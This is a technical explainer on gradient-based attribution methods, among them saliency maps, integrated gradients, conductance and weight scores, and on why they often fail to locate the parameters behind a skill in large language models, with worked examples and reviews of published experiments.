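# Why gradient-based attribution struggles to isolate the parameters behind a skill in a large language model

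## What do saliency maps and integrated gradients measure, and what are they being asked to find?

Gradient-based attribution methods use derivatives to explain a neural network's output. Each method gives every input or internal part of the network an attribution score, a number that represents its contribution to one chosen output. The methods come from image classification, where the scores form a heatmap over the pixels of a photograph. Researchers have since applied them inside large language models to look for the neurons or weights behind a particular fact or ability.

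A high attribution score is often a poor guide to the parameters a skill depends on. The score may measure the wrong quantity, it may measure the right quantity badly, or there may be no unique set of parameters to find. These explanations call for different remedies, and the first step in telling them apart is to examine what each formula computes.

### The parts of a language model

A large language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Almost all current models are transformers, which first replace each token with a vector of numbers called its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers that each add to it, and the running total is called the residual stream.

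Each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and its MLP (multilayer perceptron) neurons to the residual stream. An attention head computes a weighted average of the vectors at the current and earlier positions, transforms it, and adds the result at the current position, so information about one word can reach another. MLP neurons work on each position separately. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the internals of language models, treats a neuron as a pair of weight vectors, $k_j$ and $v_j$. A nonlinear function converts the dot product of the residual stream and $k_j$ into a single number, the neuron's activation $s_j$. The neuron then adds $s_j v_j$ to the stream.

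The vectors of a layer's neurons make up two weight matrices, and each attention head has four smaller matrices. The parameters are the entries of these matrices. Training sets their values, which then stay fixed, whereas activations change with every prompt. A score for an activation is therefore not a score for a parameter, but the two are connected because forcing $s_j$ to zero on every prompt has the same effect as deleting $v_j$.

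After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. In an attribution study of a language model, the "output" is usually the logit or the probability of one next token.

### Gradient saliency

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the score that a classifier gives to a class such as "dog". They began with the easy case. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, so they replaced it with its best linear approximation around the image at hand, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the class score $S_c$:

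$$\text{saliency}_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

For a colour image, they took the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. Computing the map takes little compute, because a single backward pass through the network (the chain-rule procedure also used in training) gives the derivative for every pixel. They differentiated the class score before normalisation, since a class's probability can also rise just because the scores of other classes fall. The resulting map is specific to one image and one class.

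A large value in a saliency map marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, though their network had learned from image labels alone. They also warned that a map might cover only the most discriminative part of an object, so they added a colour-based step to recover the rest.

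The method also works for text. A token's embedding is a vector, so the derivative with respect to it is also a vector, and the score is that vector's length. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) computes this score for the logit of a chosen next word in LLaMA-3.2, an openly available language model. In one prompt, the method attributes the prediction that a person is "liberal" mainly to the input token "Columbia", and the prediction "conservative" to "the South".

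Sensitivity of this kind is easy to confuse with contribution. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a toy model of savings, in which capital after ten years is $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$ for two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. Suppose the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The first then contributed 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars, even though its derivative is smaller. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports the same gap in a regression network. The plain gradient gave three variables with linear effects a relevance of about one throughout, which reflects the model's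 sensitivity but does not measure how much each variable added to a given prediction.

### Input-times-gradient

The obvious repair is to multiply the derivative by the input itself:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. In the savings example, it gives the correct values, 105,000 and 10,000. Zero is the baseline here, a reference value that represents the input's absence. Using a different baseline $x_i'$ means replacing $x_i$ in the formula with $(x_i - x_i')$.

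The estimate extends a tangent line from the actual input back to the baseline. It is exact if the function is straight between those points, but it can be wrong by any amount if the function bends, as neural networks do in many places.

### Integrated gradients and the flat region

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the problem with a network of one input. It uses the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

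$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Suppose a function's output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Changing $x$ from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. But the function is saturated at $x = 2$, so its gradient there is zero, and multiplying the gradient by the input gives $2 \times 0 = 0$.

Their remedy is to take the derivative at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input and to use the average:

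$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and the score is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which equals the full change in the output.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

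$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i') \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

The toy network's score is 0.9 with 20 points and 0.98 with 100, if the slope at the corner is counted as zero. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. Each step requires another gradient computation.

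*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network with two inputs whose output stops rising once their sum reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, either alone is enough to keep the output at its maximum, so the gradients are zero and setting just one input to zero has no effect. Integrated gradients still gives each input half the credit.

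| Score, with baseline 0 | One input, $x = 2$ | Two inputs, both 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Change on setting one input to 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 |

### What the axioms fix and what they leave open

Integrated gradients owes much of its standing to a set of axioms, properties that a good score ought to have whatever the network. The best known is completeness:

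$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The scores add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. Each score therefore has a unit and a sign, and the arithmetic can be checked: if the sum doesn't match the difference, $m$ is too small. Sensitivity requires that if the input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the output changes, that feature gets a non-zero score. The plain gradient violated this property above. A companion axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that doesn't affect the function's output. Implementation invariance requires identical scores for two networks that compute the same function, even if their internal structure differs. Linearity requires that the scores for a weighted sum of two networks be the same weighted sum of their scores.

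Sundararajan and colleagues use a theorem from the economics of cost-sharing to show that the only methods satisfying completeness, implementation invariance, linearity and the zero-score axiom are those that integrate gradients along a path from baseline to input. Among single paths, only the straight line always gives interchangeable inputs equal scores.

Completeness fixes only the total of the scores, so methods that satisfy it can divide that total differently. Take the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could switch on, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective. The division also depends on the baseline. *Local Additive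 Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the product $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1) as an example. The scores are one half each from a baseline of (0, 0), but 0 and 1 from a baseline of (1, 0), and both results are correct for their baselines. For text, the usual baseline is an all-zero embedding, which corresponds to no actual word. Sundararajan and colleagues justify it by observing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with a small norm.

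Any search for a set of parts also needs scores that work for groups. Ideally, the scores of the parts in a group would add up to the effect of removing the whole group. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of input-times-gradient, integrated gradients and one-at-a-time removal achieves this for every group size unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per part cannot capture interactions between parts. They tested this on a network that recognises handwritten digits by deleting pixels in order of their scores. The order from one-at-a-time removal changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order from integrated gradients changed it more.

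### From one prediction to a skill

Saliency maps (Simonyan et al.) and integrated gradients (Sundararajan et al.) were both designed to measure how much each input accounts for a single prediction. Sarpong and Commey still define attribution as decomposing a single prediction into contributions from its features, and they exclude research on the internal workings of networks from their survey. Sundararajan et al. say that their method does not address how inputs interact or what logic the network uses.

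Finding the parameters behind a skill is a different task. To learn which weights enable a model to add two-digit numbers, researchers have to examine its internal parts, cover thousands of possible sums, and identify a set of weights that work together. The formulas can at least produce numbers for internal parts, because the output has a derivative with respect to every activation and weight. To cover many prompts, researchers average the scores over a dataset, and the result depends on whether they keep the signs. A neuron that scores +1 on half the sums and −1 on the other half averages 0 with signs kept and 1 with absolute values.

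The mismatch is clearest in implementation invariance, the axiom that networks computing the same function should receive the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it by pointing out that when a network has more degrees of freedom than it needs, training can arrive at either of two sets of parameter values that compute the same function. They argue that the input scores should not depend on which set training reached. But a search for the parameters behind a skill needs to detect such differences in parameter values, and the axiom requires that attributions not reflect them.

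It also matters whether the parameters are supposed to be behind a skill, a fact or a trained-in behaviour. A skill is an ability that generalises over many inputs, such as addition or translation. A fact is a single stored association, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. A trained-in behaviour is a way of responding, such as refusing dangerous requests, that a model could lose without losing any knowledge or ability. Much of the evidence on localisation, the claim that a particular subset of parts is responsible for something, concerns facts, which are convenient because a few prompts and a one-word answer are enough to test one. A method that succeeds with a fact may not work for addition, where the correct answer changes with every prompt and most of the sums in a test may never have appeared in training.

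### What would count as finding the parameters

Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 sums right and someone proposes a subset of its parameters as the seat of addition. The proposal makes three separate predictions:

- **Necessity.** Removing the subset destroys the skill, so that accuracy falls to the level of guessing.
- **Sufficiency.** The subset supports the skill alone, so that accuracy stays near 95 with everything else removed.
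- **Specificity.** Other abilities survive the subset's removal, so that the model still translates and answers questions as well as before.

Passing one test is weak evidence of passing the others. The whole network is trivially necessary and sufficient for addition. The embedding matrix is also necessary, but that doesn't make it the location of arithmetic, because the model can do nothing without it. If two groups of neurons can each do addition alone, either group is sufficient and neither is necessary. A claim to have located a skill should therefore include the size of the subset and a comparison with random subsets of the same size, because removing enough of any network will ruin its arithmetic.

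Researchers usually check such claims by intervening on components (neurons, attention heads, layer blocks or groups of weights). Ablation is the natural test of whether a component is necessary. It involves setting the component's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and measuring what changes. But later layers may then receive vectors unlike any that occurred in training, and performance can drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same objection to tests that delete pixels from images.

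Activation patching replaces a component's value with its value on another prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe a version in which the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" until the model no longer predicts "Seattle". The experimenter then copies a single internal vector from the undisturbed run into the disturbed one and measures how much of the prediction returns. A large recovery is evidence that the vector carries the missing information, but it doesn't show that the vector is strictly sufficient, because the rest of the network is still running.

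Both checks are slow because every component requires its own pass through the model. A network with 32 layers of 10,000 neurons each would need 320,000 passes for a single prompt. One backward pass gives gradient scores for all of them, so Zhang and colleagues present gradients as a quick way to screen components before the slower interventions. Gradients can serve this purpose because of the Taylor estimate from earlier, in which the activation multiplied by its gradient approximates the drop in output from setting that activation to zero.

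The score therefore estimates how necessary a single component is on a single prompt. Even a perfect estimate would be zero for each of the two inputs in the saturated network above, although removing both would take the output from 1 to 0. The score does not measure sufficiency or specificity, because the formula includes neither the output of a network reduced to the chosen parts nor the model's performance on any other task.

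## How far can the scores be trusted for the input words themselves?

The same formula scores input words and neurons, so a fault that appears in the input scores will recur inside the network. Faults are also easier to find in the input scores. Researchers can delete a word and run the model again, or write a prompt in which they know which words matter, but they don't know in advance which neurons a trained model uses for a skill such as addition.

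### Maps that survive the loss of the network

Researchers at first judged saliency maps largely by eye, and a map that covered the bird in a photograph looked right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that this proves little, because some maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector run on the same photographs. An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness and doesn't use a neural network.

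They instead destroyed what a network had learned and checked whether its maps changed. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down until nothing learned was left. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a photograph classifier. In the other test, they shuffled the labels of small images, such as handwritten digits, and trained new networks on them. Those networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but could only guess on new images. A map that reflects what a network has learned about digits should look different for a network that has learned nothing general about them.

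The maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM, which uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer of an image network, changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, gave nearly the same map no matter how many layers were randomized.

After several rounds of randomisation, the maps from integrated gradients and input-times-gradient still showed the outline of the bird, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score still resembled the original. But when pixels were ranked by signed score, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Whether integrated gradients passes the test therefore depends on how similarity is measured.

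Adebayo and colleagues traced the surviving outline to the multiplication by the input. A black background pixel has the value zero, so its product with the gradient is always zero, and the shape of the digit remains visible. For a linear model with random weights, the plain gradient produces white noise, but integrated gradients produces a noisy copy of the image. The formula contains the same multiplication when it scores a neuron, so a neuron with a large activation can receive a large score even if its gradient is arbitrary.

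The outcome also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the comparison with pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. One network learned to name the shape in a picture and another learned to name the digit, so a faithful map had to move from one object to the other. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test. Some methods may have done so badly on the original test because a single digit on a black background leaves little else for a map to highlight. Randomisation can show that a method is insensitive to the network on a particular task, but it can't show that a map that changed is correct, because nobody has the correct map to compare it with.

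### Words have no halfway point

Integrated gradients uses gradients computed along a straight path from a baseline to the input. If the input is a photograph and the baseline is a black image, every point between them is a darker version of the photograph. But a language model's vocabulary has a fixed list of embeddings, and the path from the zero vector to the embedding of "excellent" passes through vectors that don't belong to any word. The model never received those vectors as input embeddings in training, so its gradients there may have little to do with how it processes text.

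Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, suggest that the path may still make sense for a single word. Borrowing an idea from Sanyal and Ren, they suggest that the path to "excellent" might pass near "okay", "decent" and "good". This is harder to argue for a whole prompt, because the method fades in all the tokens together and a half-faded prompt may no longer pose the same task. The average would then mix gradients from the actual task with gradients from inputs that pose a different task or none. Ye and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation of their results, but they did not test it separately.

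A different baseline can also reverse the ranking of two words. Suppose a model's output is $2x_1 + x_2$, where the two words' embeddings are single numbers, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. With a baseline of zero, the scores are 2 and 3, so the second word ranks higher. With a baseline of 2 for both words, the scores are −2 and 1, so the first word ranks higher by absolute size. Both sets of scores satisfy completeness.

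For real text, candidate baselines include the zero vector and the embedding of the padding token, which fills short texts out to a fixed length. Ye and colleagues tried both on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, and the zero vector gave better results on all six of their tasks. They also cite research on BERT, an older model trained to fill in masked words. In that research, the mask token was the best baseline, and the other two performed about equally well. Models that generate text from left to right have no mask token. A baseline that works for one kind of model may therefore be unavailable or inferior for another, and the axioms don't determine which to use.

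Attribution methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. At most one of two conflicting rankings can correctly answer a given question, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

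### Finding the decisive example in a prompt

To check a ranking, researchers need a prompt whose important part they know. Ye and colleagues built such prompts for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. In one task, the examples turn two letters into four, which fits both "add two letters" and "double the number of letters". One more example turns three letters into five, which fits only "add two letters". If the model then applies the rule correctly to a new case, it should have relied on this decisive example, and a good attribution method should give that example the highest score.

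Ye and colleagues wrote five tasks of this kind and a simpler one in which the model looks up the value paired with a key. Each task had 360 questions, with 10, 50 or 100 examples in the prompt. The six models came from the Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral families and had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. The researchers first trained each model further on each task to make sure it could solve the task, and left out any questions it still got wrong.

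Ye and colleagues compared gradient saliency, input-times-gradient and integrated gradients with direct removal, which blocks the model's attention to an example and records how far the probability of the right answer falls. For the gradient methods, they summed the scores of an example's tokens to get the example's score. They also asked the models which example was most informative. With ten examples, a random ranking puts the decisive one first 10% of the time and in the top two 20% of the time.

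Direct removal did best overall. Of the three gradient methods, the simplest was usually the most accurate. It uses only the size of the gradient, without multiplying by the input or integrating along a path. Integrated gradients had the lowest accuracy of the three on all six tasks. No method did well on three of the tasks, whose rules concerned features such as verb tense or the presence of an adjective.

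Ye and colleagues' comparison was slightly uneven. They used removal, gradient saliency and input-times-gradient to score each example's effect on the difference between the right answer and the answer the rival rule would give, but they used integrated gradients to score its effect on the right answer alone. The effects of words that make both answers more likely cancel out in the difference but not in the right answer's probability, so some of the gap may come from the choice of output rather than the integration path.

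The errors of direct removal show that the known answer is also less certain than it looks. In one task, the correct rule depended on either a verb such as "like" or the type of object. Ye and colleagues reran the prompts on Gemma-2 2B without the decisive example. The model got every question right when the verb rule was correct and every question wrong when the object rule was correct. It had a default rule, and when that rule was right, it didn't need the decisive example. Direct removal ranked that example first in 50.3% of cases on this task, compared with 92.2% on the task of adding or doubling letters, where the model's default was much weaker. A low score for the decisive example can therefore be accurate, because removing the example would change nothing.

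Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, while the models' own answers tended to become more accurate, especially in two of the tasks. The six models tested were from 2023 and 2024, and none had more than 27 billion parameters because the researchers lacked the resources to compute gradients for a 70-billion-parameter model. Longer prompts did not have the same effect on Gemma-2 2B, where the gradient methods kept or improved their accuracy as the number of examples rose from 10 to 100. Over that range, the chance that two randomly chosen examples would include the decisive one fell from 20% to 2%.

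Gradient-based scores do better in tests on ordinary text. Liu and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors in six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct next word. They combined the three results into one number, which is more negative when the chosen tokens matter more. For LLaMA-3.2 3B on passages whose last word depends on distant clues, randomly chosen tokens scored −0.23, integrated gradients −0.69, input-times-gradient −1.12 and the length of the plain gradient −1.16. Every gradient method beat random choice in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

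Integrated gradients was far behind the simpler methods in some of those combinations and level with them in others. It came first on German-to-English translation with Gemma-3 4B, scoring −1.34 against −1.17 for input-times-gradient. Liu and colleagues suspect that the pattern depends on the model's architecture, since Gemma-3 alternates between layers that attend to nearby tokens and layers that attend to the whole text. Gradient scores for words do contain real information, but integrated gradients, the most elaborate of the three formulas, is not reliably the best.

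### Flat regions in a language model

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, attribute many of these failures to flat regions like the one in the earlier ReLU example. Their example is the function $f(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of the inputs. At $z = -10$, the slope is about 0.000045, so a gradient score is close to zero, but raising $z$ to 5 would raise the output to about 5.

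Integrated gradients helps only if its path leaves the flat region. If the baseline is at $z = -12$, the output barely differs between baseline and input, so by completeness the scores add up to about 0.00004. They correctly account for that difference, but they don't show whether the input could affect the output.

The remedy that Pramanik and colleagues propose, HETA, combines three quantities for each token $i$ and the predicted token $T$:

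$$\text{Attr}(x_i \to x_T) = M_T[i]\,\big(\beta\, S_i^{(T)} + \gamma\, \mathcal{I}(x_i \to x_T)\big)$$

The factor $M_T[i]$ is the token's share of the attention-weighted information that flows to the position of the prediction. The term $S_i^{(T)}$ measures curvature, or how fast the gradient changes as the token's embedding changes. It comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A language model's Hessian is too large to write out, so the method estimates the necessary parts from the matrix's products with random vectors. The term $\mathcal{I}$ measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change when the token is masked. The experiments set both weights, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to 0.5.

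Curvature doesn't solve the problem in their own example. The second derivative of $\log(1 + e^z)$ at $z = -10$ is also about 0.000045, because a flat region has almost no curvature either. Second derivatives help where the slope is zero only at a single point, such as the bottom of a bowl. The masking term can detect an effect on the far side of a flat region because it makes a finite change to the input. But it requires a separate run of the model for every token, the computation that gradients were meant to avoid.

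Pramanik and colleagues compared HETA with nine other methods. In one test, they used texts that place distracting sentences between related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". They scored the methods with Soft-NC, which disturbs the input according to the attribution scores and measures how much the model's output shifts. Higher values indicate more faithful attribution scores. ReAgent, which they call the strongest of the other methods, needs no access to the model's internals.

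| Soft-NC on texts with distractors | Integrated gradients | ReAgent | HETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 1.87 | 1.68 | 10.3 |
| Phi-3 Medium, 14 billion | 1.95 | 1.66 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 0.13 | 1.55 | 9.9 |

The measure resembles HETA's own masking term, which gives HETA an advantage. Integrated gradients scores higher than ReAgent on the two smaller models, although Pramanik and colleagues describe ReAgent as consistently second. The sharp drop in integrated gradients' score on the 70-billion-parameter model fits the tendency Ye and colleagues found, but the three models come from different developers, so they differ in more than size.

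In a second comparison, Pramanik and colleagues made 2,000 paragraphs by joining part of a story to a scientific passage that answered a question. They then subtracted the story's share of the attribution from the share on the passage's relevant words. Integrated gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41, which would mean that it gave more weight to the irrelevant story. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10. But the difference between two shares of the same total can't exceed 1, so the published numbers can't be on the scale they defined. The labels for the relevant words came from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, although the results table lists them as human annotations. The flat-region argument still holds for gradients, but these figures are weak evidence for the size of HETA's advantage.

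### Opposite behaviour with the same score

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that better baselines and more careful paths cannot repair integrated gradients for one of the most common uses of its scores, which is to predict how the output will respond to a change in an input. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would improve the chance of approval, or a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. Bilodeau and colleagues quote researchers who analyzed clinical trials and took scores near zero to mean that a rule about who could join a trial had no effect on overall survival.

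The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- **The method is complete.** Its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline (or from the average over several baselines).
- **The method is linear.** If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients meets this condition and the previous one, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on the Shapley value from game theory.
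- **The class of possible models is rich enough.** It must include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Networks of ReLU units can represent any function made of straight pieces if they are large enough.
- **The baseline lies outside the range of changes in question.** If the question is what happens when an input of 1 moves by up to 0.1, the baseline can't lie between 0.9 and 1.1.

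A function of one input can show how the proof works. The input is $x = 1$ and the baseline is 0. With only one input, completeness fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$, whatever the function does elsewhere. The line $f(x) = x$ has a score of 1, and increasing the input raises the output. Another function climbs in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, then falls with a slope of −1. It also equals 1 at $x = 1$, so it has the same score, but increasing the input lowers the output.

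| Behaviour between 0.9 and 1.1 | Output at baseline 0 | Output at input 1 | Gradient at input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Falls | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Stays flat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rises | −4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Rises | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first three functions behave differently near the input but have the same score. The last two behave exactly like the first near the input, but their scores are 5 and 0 because their values at the baseline differ. A positive score therefore doesn't imply that a larger input gives a larger output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the input has no effect. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs by letting us treat one input's function separately from the rest.

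Suppose someone sees only the scores and has to say whether the output rises or falls near the input. They may use any rule they like, including one that involves chance. Let $p_{\text{rise}}$ be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models that rise in a given way, and $p_{\text{fall}}$ the lowest over all models that fall in a given way. The theorem states that

$$p_{\text{rise}} + p_{\text{fall}} \le 1$$

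In the table, a rising model and a falling model have the same score, so any rule based only on the score must answer "rising" with the same probability $q$ for both. It is then right with probability $q$ for the rising model and $1 - q$ for the falling one. These probabilities always sum to 1, so no rule can have a higher total than a coin flip, which is right with probability ½ for each model.

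Integrated gradients satisfies completeness and linearity, and the theorem restricts the conclusions that anyone can draw from its scores. Sarpong and Commey make a different claim when they summarise the theorem as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The restriction does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can always detect whether the output is sensitive to an input, provided that the change is small enough. In the table, it has the right sign in every row.

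This worst-case result shows that misleading models exist in a rich class, but not that training tends to produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average cases. For functions of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a bell curve, they proved that, under a condition on the baseline, the sign of any complete and linear score differs from that of the slope at $x = 1$ for between a quarter and a half of the functions. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets of tables or images and moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range to see how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing. The plain gradient could do better on simple tables, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. None of the networks was a language model, so the experiments don't show how often the problem arises with text.

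The theorem also doesn't directly apply to ablation, because it requires the baseline to lie outside the range of changes, and ablation moves a value all the way to the baseline. Completeness ensures that integrated gradients gives the exact effect of ablation when there is only one input, but with several inputs the method can still be wrong, as it was for the saturated network with two inputs.

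Methods that directly target the question also remain possible, including ones that learn their scores by optimising for it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the simplest approach, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model on many altered inputs. Their reference measurements used 20 altered copies for each input. At that rate, testing every word in a 50-word sentence would take 1,000 runs, while testing every parameter in a model with 7 billion parameters would take 140 billion.

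## What happens when the scores are moved from inputs to parameters?

A saliency map for a 50-token prompt has 50 scores, one for each token. It may show that the tokens "27" and "35" determined the answer "62", but not which of the model's billions of parameters did the addition. To look inside the model, researchers instead differentiate the output with respect to internal quantities. Zhang and colleagues list studies that apply the same formulas to neuron activations, attention heads' outputs, whole weight matrices and individual weights.

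Unlike a word, which belongs to one prompt, a weight is used in processing every prompt. Deleting a word leaves a shorter text, but it is less obvious what a model without a given weight should look like. A model can also compute exactly the same function with different weights.

### Scores for neurons

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients to neurons. They kept the path from the baseline input to the actual input and used the chain rule to work out how much of the inputs' credit passes through a neuron $y$. They call the result conductance:

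$$\text{Cond}^y(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial y} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that a neuron's conductance can be computed without summing over inputs. As the input moves from its baseline to its actual value, the neuron's activation does too. Conductance multiplies each small change in the activation by the gradient at that point, then adds up the products. It is therefore integrated gradients applied to a hidden layer, along whatever path the layer's activations follow.

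Conductance keeps the completeness property, so the scores of all the neurons in a layer add up to the change in the output, provided every route from input to output passes through that layer. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past each MLP layer, so the scores of its neurons may not add up to the full change.

Activation-times-gradient can give a neuron a score larger than the output itself, a problem that conductance corrects. In a variant of an example from Dhamdhere and colleagues, a neuron copies its input, $y = x$, and the output is $\text{ReLU}(y - 1)$. At $x = 1.1$ the output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, so activation-times-gradient gives the neuron a score of 1.1, eleven times the output. Conductance gives it a score of 0.1, equal to the output.

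The advantage was less clear in a trained network. Dhamdhere and colleagues took 100 photographs and, for each method, picked the ten highest-scoring filters in an image classifier (a filter is a group of neurons that look for the same pattern in different parts of the image), then removed them one at a time. The drop in the class score had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with activation-times-gradient. They argue that removing one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient, which favours activation-times-gradient. That is a fair point, but removing a single component is also how one tests whether it is necessary. Conductance did better when they averaged scores over a class of images and trained a new classifier on the top five filters, reaching 69% accuracy against 57%. That result shows that the filters carry information about the class, but not that the network depends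 on them.

In a network that classifies handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues removed a tenth of a layer's neurons at once and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for a single gradient multiplied by the activation's difference from its baseline. Integrating the gradients, as conductance does, made no practical difference there, although they warn that it could matter elsewhere because of saturation.

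A second way to apply integrated gradients to neurons keeps the prompt fixed and scales the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value. If only one neuron is scaled, its score equals the effect of setting it to zero, which you can measure with one forward pass and no gradients. Gradients save computation only when many neurons are scaled together, and then each neuron's score depends on the others' activations along the path.

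### Scores for weights

Much of the experience with weight scores comes from pruning, which deletes weights to make a network smaller. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, describe a family of pruning scores built on one product:

$$S_i = \theta_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_i}$$

Input-times-gradient can be applied to a weight $\theta_i$ instead of an input. The score is then $\theta_i \, \partial F / \partial \theta_i$, where $F$ is any single number computed from the network's output. It estimates how much $F$ would fall if the weight were set to zero. One of the first pruning methods kept the score's sign, and later methods used its absolute value or its square.

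The product has a simple relation to the neuron scores. Suppose a layer without bias terms computes $y_t = W x_t$ at each token position $t$, and let $g_{t,i}$ be the gradient of $F$ with respect to the output $y_{t,i}$. The layer uses the same matrix at every position, so the gradient for one weight is a sum over tokens:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial W_{ij}} = \sum_t g_{t,i}\, x_{t,j}$$

Multiplying by the weight and adding along row $i$ gives

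$$\sum_j W_{ij} \frac{\partial F}{\partial W_{ij}} = \sum_t g_{t,i} \sum_j W_{ij}\, x_{t,j} = \sum_t g_{t,i}\, y_{t,i}$$

The right-hand side is the activation-times-gradient score of output neuron $i$, summed over the prompt. The weight scores in a row therefore divide the neuron's existing score among its weights.

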